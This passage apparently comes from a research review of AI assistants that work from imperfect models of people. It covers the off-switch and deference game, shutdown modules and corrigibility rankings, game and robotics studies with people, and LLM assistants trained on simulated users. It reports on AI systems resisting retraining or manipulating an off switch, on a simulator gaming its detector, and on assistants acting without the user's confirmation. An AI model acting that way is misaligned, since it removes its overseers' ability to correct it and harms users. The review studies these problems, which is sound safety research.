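In the original game, the assistant's uncertainty is given. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead derives it from data. The person first compares pairs of options, and the assistant uses these comparisons to estimate how much the person values each option. It then acts, does nothing or defers. This is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message about it to the other.

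Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. If the person makes random mistakes and the assistant is certain of their preferences, deferring is never the best choice. If the person makes mistakes and the assistant is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on how much error and uncertainty there is. If deferring requires any effort from the person, an assistant that is certain of their preferences won't defer even if they are perfectly rational.

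In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Three others that approximated the full range of possible preferences did defer, and they made similar decisions. This partly answers Neth's objection that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute, since a rough version was much better than none. However, every assistant was given the correct form and size of the person's errors, so the simulations don't test a wrong model of how the person makes decisions.

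The paper's treatment of incomplete preferences does. People sometimes can't rank two options because each is better in a different way. Training data for language models usually forces them to choose anyway. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person in this position weighs the two considerations slightly differently each time. The choices then look like those of someone who makes random mistakes, and the apparent noise is

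τ · |(difference on the first consideration) − (difference on the second)|

where τ measures how much the weights vary.

Suppose draft A is 3 points better than draft B on brevity and 2 points worse on thoroughness. The person weighs both about equally, and τ is 0.1. Draft A is 0.5 points better on average, the noise is also 0.5, and the person picks A about 84% of the time. If A were 0.5 points better on both counts, they would pick it every time. An assistant that assumes one fixed scale of value would treat the 16% of choices for B as errors. If it were also certain of its estimate, it would stop deferring to a person who had made no mistakes.

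Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant learn several scales of value instead of one. They prove that, if the person is rational, no alternative then beats deferring on every scale. This is weaker than the original result, because the same may be true of acting without permission. Their result depends largely on the assumption that the assistant takes no action when it can't rank its options.

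### Deference as a fixed rule

The remaining reply is to make the assistant's obedience independent of its model of the human. Carey proposes a small shutdown module whose code designers could rigorously verify. The module should work even if the assistant's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong, and the assistant should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

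Benavoli and colleagues express the rule through the assistant's preferences. A simple version adds a bonus for obeying a shutdown order to the value of the assistant's other tasks. The bonus has to exceed anything the assistant could gain by disobeying, so it must grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all the tasks look equally good. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic order, in which the assistant first compares options by whether they comply with the person's decision to shut it down or leave it on, and considers the tasks only to break ties.

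*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) ranks five separate goals in a similar way, including deference, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth. The reward for ordinary tasks has an upper limit, so finite gaps between the goals' weights can keep the ranking intact. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) argues that a partly learned goal often gives an AI system a reason to resist further training, and proposes a way to modify goals to remove that reason.

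With a fixed rule, the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the person is reliable enough to obey, which is an important advantage over the off-switch game. But it would therefore also stop for the toddler, so the designer has to decide in advance who may use the switch. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people make mistakes about the tasks but not about shutdown itself. They also leave open how to build their ranking into a real system, and how to stop an assistant from accepting a loss now so that it can manipulate the switch later.

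The rule works best where stopping is safe. A qualified pilot can take over from an aircraft's autopilot, but many other systems would need a planned way to stop safely before anyone could rely on switching them off.

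## Experiments with people in games and robotics

Real people depart from a model of human decision-making in ways nobody planned, and they also adjust to the assistant they get. Games are convenient for studying this because the researcher can set the goal and use the score to measure how much the assistant helps.

### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The kitchens are cramped or awkwardly laid out, so cooks who misread each other collide or wait for help that never comes.

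Developers often train game-playing AI by self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. This works well against opponents, because their mistakes only help the AI, but when two players share a score, a mistake by either hurts both. Self-play also in effect assumes a model of the human, since the AI learns to expect a partner who plays exactly as it does.

The researchers compared this with a rough imitation of people. They recorded 12 to 17 two-person games in each of five kitchens and trained a small neural network on half the recordings to predict a person's next action. They then trained an AI partner to play with this imitation. The imitation sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in the same place.

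Sixty people recruited on Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with one of three AI partners. One partner had trained with the imitation of human play, one with itself and one with a small population of other AIs. The partner trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other partners in the remaining two. So training with a crude model of people worked better than assuming that people play like the AI.

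The advantage was smaller than in simulations, probably because people adapted. In one kitchen, the self-play partner kept taking the same route to the serving counter even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move. Such adjustment makes a bad human model less harmful, but it requires extra work from the person.

Carroll and colleagues also excluded 41 games, mainly because people seemed to be testing the AI's limits or getting in its way instead of trying to score. With all games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding uncooperative players is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but they are among the most informative participants for a study of robustness because the human model fits them worst.

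The results also depended on how the AI used the human model. In simulations, the researchers tested a planner that searched for the best response to the imitation and treated each of the imitation's actions as certain. When they paired this planner with a second imitation, trained on the other half of the same recordings, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The partner that had learned by practising with the first imitation coped much better with the second. The planner's test was unusually harsh because neither player ever acted at random, so nothing broke the loops. Still, it shows that a modest error in the human model can be disastrous for one assistant and tolerable for another.

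### Partners with preferences of their own

Training with a varied pool of partners can make an AI more adaptable without any human data. But if every partner in the pool is trying to maximise the game's score, the AI never trains with a partner that has a different goal. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, demonstrate this problem in a kitchen game where the tomatoes are far from the pots. Onion soup is more efficient to make, so all the partners in an ordinary pool learn to make it. An AI trained with them adds onions to a person's half-finished tomato soup and ruins it.

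Their method trains the main AI with a pool of 36 practice partners, and the AI learns to respond to what they do. Half of the partners have a hidden reward function made from random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup. The paper proves that some hidden reward function can account for any fixed way of playing. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar fact to show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. The fact is useful here because the AI only needs to cooperate with the person's behaviour, whatever the true reason for it.

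Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, first played freely and ranked the AI partners, then tried to score as highly as possible. The researchers also tested the partners with simple programs that were not in the training pool:

| Test | Three earlier methods | Pool with hidden preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant tomatoes, program that only adds tomatoes: score | 16 to 23 | 278 |
| Distant tomatoes, people who preferred onions: score | 325 to 344 | 340 |
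| Distant tomatoes, people: times the AI correctly added to a tomato soup | 0 | 1.41 |
| Many orders, people: score | 317 to 324 | 383 |

In the free-play stage, people clearly preferred the partner trained with hidden preferences. That partner scored about the same as the others in two simple kitchens with only onions, and significantly higher in the most complex kitchen.

Preparing the AI for odd preferences therefore barely reduced its performance with people who played the game as intended, and it helped a great deal with some who didn't. But the designers had to choose the events that the hidden rewards could depend on. The AI might still work poorly with someone who cared about something missing from that list, such as never crossing their partner's path.

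Yu and colleagues also found small differences between methods when they tested them with the earlier simulated users, which covered only a narrow range of human behavior. An assistant can therefore look robust in a test because the simulated users are too similar to each other.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varies coordination conventions, such as which way the cooks walk around a ring-shaped kitchen. Twenty-five people played with four AI partners. Only the partner built to handle different conventions beat people's average score with an expert human partner, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

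### When a theory about drivers is wrong

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used simulated drivers to violate a robot's assumptions one at a time. Two trucks block the lanes ahead of a robot car, which does best by merging in front of a car in the free lane. That car's driver will make room if the robot moves over.

The robot could use a "theory of mind" model, which assumes that drivers pursue goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learns how much they care about each. Or it could use a "black-box" model, a neural network that predicts what drivers will do without assuming they have goals.

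When the theory was right, the robot merged successfully even if it had only seen people driving alone, because the model already assumed that drivers avoid collisions. With the black-box model, the robot expected no reaction and waited for the other car to pass. Letting it collect more data didn't help, because it never tried to merge and so never saw a driver make room. Xu and colleagues described this kind of self-confirming behaviour. The black-box model caught up only when the researchers supplied data from the ideal manoeuvre, and it needed about ten times as much data.

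The researchers then had the drivers depart from the theory in eight ways. Some drivers had blind spots or planned only one step ahead, others panicked when a car came close behind, and one type tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot did better at first in all the reported cases, and in most of them the black-box robot eventually did as well but no better.

Part of this robustness was luck. The robot merged because the theory wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down. Merging was the better choice in the long run, but the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead and would have rejected it if the prediction had been accurate. The two errors happened to cancel out. In another task, or with a better planner, the same wrong prediction could cause a crash.

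Swamy and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the task, in which the robot approached a slower car from behind with the goal of getting the driver to move over. Almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so they replaced the task with one in which predictions mattered more. A designer who tests an assistant only on tasks like the earlier one could conclude that the human model hardly matters.

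### Correcting for what a person believes

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* treats mistakes as evidence of false beliefs about how the world works. Reddy and colleagues tested this approach with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Their assistant works in three steps:

1. It watches the player try to land at known sites.
2. It searches for the game physics under which the player's actions would have made the most sense, assuming a Boltzmann-rational player.
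3. When the player presses a button later, it works out where they expected the lander to go and chooses the real action that comes closest.

In symbols, the assistant picks the action a that minimises

KL(T_believed(s′ | s, button) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

The assistant can therefore help without knowing where the player wants to land. For example, suppose a player fires the engine briefly, expecting to slow the lander's fall to 2 metres per second. If that would actually slow it only to 4, the assistant fires the engine for longer.

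The player has to show the assistant more than one task. If the player always aims for the same site, the assistant could explain any action by assuming the player thinks every button leads there. The study used nine landing sites and also limited the physics to a few adjustable quantities.

The assistant inferred that people thought the game ran slower than it did, which fits their habit of reacting too late to gravity. With its help, people had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18.

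But the study compared this help only with no help. The results show that the inferred beliefs were accurate enough to be useful, but not how much worse the assistant would have done if it had inferred them wrongly. The assisted lander also flew 30% slower on average, which might benefit any beginner, whatever they believed about gravity.

### Changing what a person sees

An assistant can also leave a person's actions alone and change the information they act on. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, designed one that shows people whatever it predicts will bring their beliefs about the situation closest to its own. Twelve people used it in four tasks:

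| Task | Person's difficulty | How the assistant helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising handwritten digits | Sees one row of the image at a time | Showed informative rows first |
| Racing a car | Sees a delayed picture | Showed a prediction of the current view |
| Finding a destination | Knows where only some landmarks are | Chose landmarks that helped the person locate themselves |
| Landing a spacecraft | Misjudges its tilt | Exaggerated the tilt indicator |

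In the first two tasks, the researchers told the assistant about the difficulty. In the other two, it had to learn about the difficulty from the person's behaviour. Performance improved substantially in all four.

To find a destination, a person has to tell similar places apart. A landmark visible from several places leaves them unsure where they are, and a landmark they don't know doesn't help. Reddy's (2022) thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, reports that an assistant that learned which landmarks people knew gave them more informative hints than one that assumed people interpreted hints the way it did. This is one of the few comparisons with real people in which researchers deliberately gave an assistant a worse human model.

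Participants always played alone before playing with the learned model, so some of their improvement could be due to practice. Reddy argues that practice had little effect, because performance stayed fairly flat until the help began and then rose sharply.

Altering a display can introduce errors if the assistant is wrong about how a person perceives it. Suppose the assistant thinks a pilot perceives only 60% of any displayed tilt. It then shows a tilt of 10 degrees as 16.7, so that the pilot will perceive 10. If the pilot really perceives tilt accurately, they will overestimate it by 6.7 degrees, whereas with the ordinary display they would have made no error. The exaggeration reduces the pilot's error only if they perceive less than 75% of the tilt.

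When an assistant can't change what people see, it can choose instructions that still work if they confuse two situations. Suppose two alarms sound alike and need different responses. The right response is worth 10 and the wrong one −20, while calling a supervisor is worth 6 for either alarm. If people mix up the alarms with probability c, separate instructions are worth

10(1 − c) − 20c = 10 − 30c

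so they beat the common instruction only when c is below about 13%. An assistant that thinks c is 5% would give separate instructions and expect 8.5. If c is really 20%, they are worth 4, and the person would be better off calling the supervisor every time.

### AssistanceZero: building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models and tested, with real people, an assistant trained on one of them. In their version of Minecraft, the person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, counting air, so there are more than 20,000 possible actions.

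A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, with the best version building 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to avoid placing them.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, how promising the current situation is and which actions are worth considering. A search procedure then simulates possible futures by trying actions for the assistant, sampling likely actions for the person and estimating how many points the two would earn. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

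The network learns its predictions by practising with a simulated person, so the assistant's idea of both the house and the builder depends on the human model. The researchers tried three kinds:

- Two models learned to build the house as well as possible. One of them approximated Boltzmann rationality.
- Three models imitated recordings of people. The recordings covered 18 games by five people, half of them played with a human helper.
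- Three models, using a method called piKL, combined these imitations with a search for actions that earn points.

The table compares four of the models with real people. The first column shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what a person building alone did. This is calculated from the paper's measure of prediction error, assuming that measure uses natural logarithms.

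| Human model | Probability given to the person's real action | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 0.0005% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained to plan well (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all recordings | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

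The Boltzmann-type model predicted people's actions about ten times worse than a uniform guess over 20,000 actions would. One likely reason is that a house can be built in many equally good orders, and a trained model settles on a few of them. The Boltzmann-type model also worked much faster than people do. The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated and led it into situations missing from the recordings.

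Adding planning corrected the speed with little loss of accuracy. The researchers could adjust the balance between imitation and planning, and they chose a setting that matched people on both measures. The model finished 60% of the house in five minutes with more weight on earning points, and 36% with more weight on imitation.

They then trained a separate assistant with each of the eight models and paired every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. A wrong human model usually made the assistant less useful but not harmful, since in most pairings the assistant still reduced the simulated person's work without leaving more of the house unfinished. But all eight models simulated people who knew the blueprint and were trying to build it, so the test doesn't cover people whose goals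 the assistant can't represent.

For the study with real people, the researchers used only the assistant trained on the combined model, shown in the table's second-to-last row. Sixteen participants each built a house from outside the training set five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying orders. They didn't know which assistant they were working with.

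People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built several blocks in the wrong place and the person removed one or two, it often removed the rest.

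A model based on five people was therefore good enough to help 16 others build unfamiliar houses. Mistakes in this task also do little harm, since a misplaced block loses one point and takes one action to remove. They would be more serious for an assistant that sends emails or deletes files.

The imitation-trained assistant differed from the one it was compared with in its whole training method as well as in the use of a human model. No real people worked with the assistants trained on the other seven human models, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing a good model. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a similar method could train language-model assistants, with another language model simulating the user.

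### Small samples and short sessions

These experiments are large enough to detect big benefits but too small to measure how an assistant's help declines as its model of people gets worse. The Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues had about 20 people per partner. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting half a standard deviation equally reliably would take about 64 people per group. Experiments can detect smaller differences by having each person play several games or try every assistant, but a sample of 12 or 16 people will still include few unusual people.

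The sessions were also short. In *CooT* (2025), a newer Overcooked study, each participant plays one game with each of seven partners in each of three kitchens. This design is good for comparing first impressions, but it gives the players little time to get used to each other. People who work with an assistant for months may learn to avoid its mistakes, or they may stop checking its work.

Researchers also usually told people what to achieve. A participant given a blueprint has a fixed goal, unlike someone planning a real house, who may change their mind during construction. The game studies therefore mostly test errors about how people pursue a goal, and provide much less evidence on errors about what the goal is. The free-play stage run by Yu and colleagues is a partial exception.

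Few experiments with people deliberately vary the error in the human model. The landmark task and Milli and Dragan's comparison of literal and pedagogic assistants are two examples. A more direct test would pair people with assistants trained on blended human models like those of Hong and colleagues, and measure how much the assistants helped. The eight Minecraft assistants would be a natural starting point because they already exist and their human models range from very poor to fairly accurate.

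## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

A language model needs a lot of practice to learn to hold long conversations, and people are slow and expensive partners, so developers often have a second language model play the user. This simulated user determines what the assistant reads and how its replies turn out, so it is the assistant's human model, just as the simulated builder was for AssistanceZero. Wherever the simulated user behaves differently from real users, the human model is misspecified.

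### Where the error enters

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train assistants with a loop that is typical of this research:

1. The simulator receives a goal, such as making a text more concise. The assistant doesn't see it.
2. The simulator writes a message and the assistant replies, for up to five rounds.
3. Two other language models, which know the goal, score the whole conversation.
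4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely, and the loop starts again.

The conversation so far is the state, and the assistant's reply is the action. The simulator supplies the transition function:

P(next state | conversation, reply) = π(next message | goal, conversation, reply)

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant planned with a similar function, π, which its designers could inspect and change. Training a language-model assistant on simulated users builds the simulator's patterns of behavior into the assistant's weights, where nobody can look up how often the assistant predicts people will follow a suggestion.

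Suppose the simulated user in the running example follows suggestions correctly 95% of the time. A suggestion then earns 9.25 points on average, so the assistant learns to always make one. If only 55% of real users follow suggestions correctly, a suggestion earns 3.25 points on average, less than the 4 points from the safe fix. More training can't correct this because it involves no real users.

The simulator also determines which situations the assistant practises. If the simulated user always gives every detail in its first message, the assistant never learns to find out what is missing. If the simulator or a similar model scores the conversation, any mistake it makes about what people like makes the reward wrong too.

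### Real customers against simulated ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant changes flight bookings or handles shop orders for a simulated customer. 451 people recruited online played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators then did the same tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

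Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, how much information users give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each combines several simple statistics. If a statistic is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth score measures whether the assistant succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures whether the simulator rates the assistant as people do.

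The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The index mostly compares averages, so it could fail to detect the error if a simulator made every user slightly impatient when a few real users are furious and the rest are calm.

The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. One reason is that simulated customers volunteer information. A person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked for them, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, helpful sentences and finished in three.

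*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap, with success between 82.4% and 84.4% for newer simulators and 63.6% for people. However, it used a newer assistant, GPT-5.5, and its figure for people is the same one that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the better assistant.

Assistants can do worse with simulated users than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant on 18 shopping tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks where it had failed all five times with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with them. Some of the difference on the tasks it had always failed is probably chance,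 since an assistant that fails a task 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row.

Changing only the simulator moved the assistant's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulator was also a worse model of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap between simulated and real success of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

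Simulators also rate assistants too generously. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants, it overrated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, although it slightly underrated task success. The benchmark's automatic reward was also a poor substitute for people's opinions, since participants considered the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the reward marked as failures. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) addresses the generous ratings by using logs of real conversations to model how users judge replies as well as what they write. Its simulated ratings agreed with real users' ratings better than those of prompted simulators did.

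It is hard to make a simulator behave more like a person by prompting it. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the prompt made the model less polite, as intended. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

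### Wordy requests and flattering search results

In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) found similar limits to prompting in conversational search, where people look for information by talking to a search system. Their simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

They trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUC was 0.88 on messages from the original simulator, and the best of four prompting methods lowered it only to 0.84. Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages lowered it to 0.45.

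On a difficult set of 116 requests, the wordy simulator made the search system look better than it was for real users. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured search quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. Real users' queries scored 0.016, and the wordy simulator overestimated this by 0.136. When real users' queries found nothing relevant, the wordy simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator's.

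The simulator still overestimated quality by 0.087 when a prompt cut its queries to nine words, so query length explained only part of the error. A designer who corrects the most visible difference between a simulator and real users may leave most of the error.

On an easier set of requests, no simulator had a detectable bias. Whether the error matters depends on the decision a developer is making. The original simulator's relevance judgements ranked search systems much as expert assessors did, because the ranking didn't depend on how the simulator phrased requests. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two systems and still be badly misled about whether either was good enough to release. The "real" messages came from the organisers of a search competition, so they may differ from ordinary users' messages.

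### Simulators trained on real conversations

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a user simulator, UserLM, on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to predict the user's next message rather than the assistant's next reply, as is usual.

They also found that better assistants can make worse simulated users. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the role of user only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94% for the larger version of UserLM. When GPT-4o left the role, it tended to answer the question itself, as an assistant would.

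As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, they didn't test people on these tasks, and UserLM left out about a quarter of the information in its instructions, compared with about 15% for the GPT-based users. UserLM may therefore have caused some of the failures. Zhou and colleagues found that assistants did worse with UserLM than with people, and attributed this to UserLM's difficulty in following complicated instructions. UserLM scored 62.0 on their index, below many prompted models.

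Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to make its successor both realistic and reliable. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, they rewarded a simulator both for conveying what the user wants and for fooling a classifier trained to spot simulated users. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator soon exploited this by writing fewer, longer messages, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it ended properly, covered at least 80% of the user's goals, avoided basic errors and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of the new simulator's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

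Suh and colleagues directly tested whether a more realistic simulator leads to a more helpful assistant, which none of these measurements shows. They trained copies of the same small assistant with the same judges and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

In the main test, 283 people worked on blog posts, stories or personal statements. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose the better one. The researchers also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, where language models score the replies.

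| Comparison | Wins with people | Wins on WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with role-played users, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned users, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned users, against trained with role-played users | 57.3% | 63.9% |

Training the assistant with a role-played user made no detectable difference when it was tested with people, although it raised the assistant's score with the role-played user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned user, which this assistant hadn't trained with, the gain was 40% smaller, from 60.9 to 72.9. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5 with that user.

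The gap between an assistant trained with fine-tuned users and one trained with role-played users widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on. Small differences in how users react lead to later situations that the assistant trained with role-played users had not encountered. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made a difference of 12.9 percentage points in creative writing but no significant difference in maths or programming, where the right answer usually doesn't depend on the user.

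Using a larger model to play the user significantly improved the assistant only when that model was fine-tuned. Role-played users were more useful on WildBench when they opened with a real user's message or had varied personalities, but they were still less useful than fine-tuned ones. The study with people didn't include these improved versions, so it may exaggerate the advantage of fine-tuning over careful prompting. It also covered only writing tasks and a small assistant with about three billion parameters.

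### Users who leave things out

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, study one precisely controlled error. Their "strong" users are cooperative simulators that state every detail. To make a "weak" user, a program deletes some sentences from the strong user's replies and marks each gap as inaudible. The weak user knows and wants the same things as the strong one, and doesn't realise that anything is missing.

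The researchers trained assistants of two sizes on each kind of user and tested them on both. The table shows their success rates when the weak users lost about 40% of their sentences. Both benchmarks involve customer service, τ²-bench in a shop and ToolWOZ in travel and restaurant bookings.

| Test and model size | Trained strong, tested strong | Trained strong, tested weak | Trained weak, tested weak | Trained weak, tested strong |
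| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench, 4 billion parameters | 53.9% | 41.2% | 39.2% | 47.1% |
| τ²-bench, 2 billion | 40.2% | 33.3% | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| ToolWOZ, 4 billion | 85.5% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 85.9% |
| ToolWOZ, 2 billion | 74.9% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 71.2% |

Assistants trained on strong users did 12.7, 6.9, 10.9 and 11.2 percentage points worse with weak users than with strong ones. Those trained on weak users did 5.5 to 11.1 points better with strong users than with weak ones. Training on weak users didn't reliably improve results with weak users. Those results ranged from 2.0 points worse to 5.6 points better than after training on strong users, which is within the noise. Mixing the two kinds of user, or gradually making users weaker during training, didn't reliably help either.

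These drops are not the same as regret. Even an assistant with a perfect model of a weak user will do worse than it would with a strong user, because it has less information. Training on weak users did not produce the best possible assistant for them. If it had, the results would mean that the wrong human model barely reduced performance.

One obstacle was that the training method gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If a conversation succeeds, a useful question about a missing date gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search. This limits the benefit of training with the right simulated user, because the method doesn't distinguish the actions that helped from those that didn't.

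Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the assistant keep hidden notes on what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. STAGPO then compares turns from different conversations where the notes describe the same situation. On ToolWOZ with weak users, the smaller assistant reached 76.8% with this method and 72.0% with ordinary training. Ordinary training reached only 60.1% when the assistant started from the same examples as STAGPO and wrote the same notes, so the notes helped only because they were used to choose which turns to compare. When trained with STAGPO on strong users instead, the assistant still reached 72.9% with weak ones. In this experiment, a better training method helped at least as much as a better match between the training users and the test users.

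A prompt warning the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often after a gap, but changed its success rate by less than 2 percentage points. At 150 places in conversations where information seemed to have been lost, restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat the text recovered 41% of that gain, but asking after every gap recovered only 12%. A later audit found labeling errors in 45 of these cases. In the other 105, a single request recovered 25% of the gain.

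The assistants were also bad at identifying missing information. When asked which booking details were missing, the larger ones listed more than half of the details they had already received. Clarifying questions help when they are about something that matters, so an assistant needs more than a model of its user as sometimes unclear.

Training with strong simulated users also made the larger assistant more likely to skip confirmation. When a customer's "yes" was lost, the untrained assistant went ahead 18% of the time, and the one trained with strong users did so 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the shop's database, so nothing in training discouraged acting without confirmation. With real customers, such an assistant could cancel an order that someone had decided to keep.

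All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the assistant could see where text was missing. Real people who forget to mention something don't mark the gap, which probably makes the problem harder.

### Varied users as an ambiguity set

More realistic simulators, such as UserLM, its successor and the fine-tuned simulated users of Suh and colleagues, improve the nominal model. They can produce many kinds of user, but in the proportions found in their training data, so the assistant learns to do well on average. Gul and colleagues train a classifier against their simulator, but the assistant still learns to do well on average because the classifier detects unrealistic users, not users whom the assistant serves badly, as the opponent in a robust method does.

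*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) aims for variety as well as realism in its simulated users. It uses a program that writes instructions for them, so that customers with the same task might be terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague. A language model repeatedly revises the program. The method favours versions whose users resemble real ones and also cover the range of real behaviour, so that no real conversation is too far from the nearest simulated one. Human judges took the simulated users for people 80.4% of the time. In a study with live users, training an assistant on the simulated users raised task success by 23% over the default. Together with the study by Suh and colleagues, this is the best evidence that training with a better model of humans helps real people.

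Phan and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train a simulator on real conversations and on 13 difficult user habits, such as changing requirements halfway through or refusing to answer questions. They then compare assistants trained with this simulator to assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. On nine other simulators, not used to train either group, the first group did better on all nine, with an average score of 29.5 against 26.1. The researchers didn't test the assistants with people.

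A varied pool of simulated users resembles the lists of types that some designers use as ambiguity sets, but these methods train for average success rather than for the worst type. Suppose 90% of simulated users are talkative and 10% are terse. One assistant succeeds with 80% of talkative users and 40% of terse ones, and another succeeds with 74% of talkative users and 70% of terse ones. Training for average success favours the first, by 76% to 73.6%, even though it fails most terse users. To use the pool as an ambiguity set, a developer would have to give more weight to the users with whom the assistant does badly, as Villin and colleagues do in their minimax training. Bao and colleagues tried mixtures of strong and weak users, but they also aimed for the best average.

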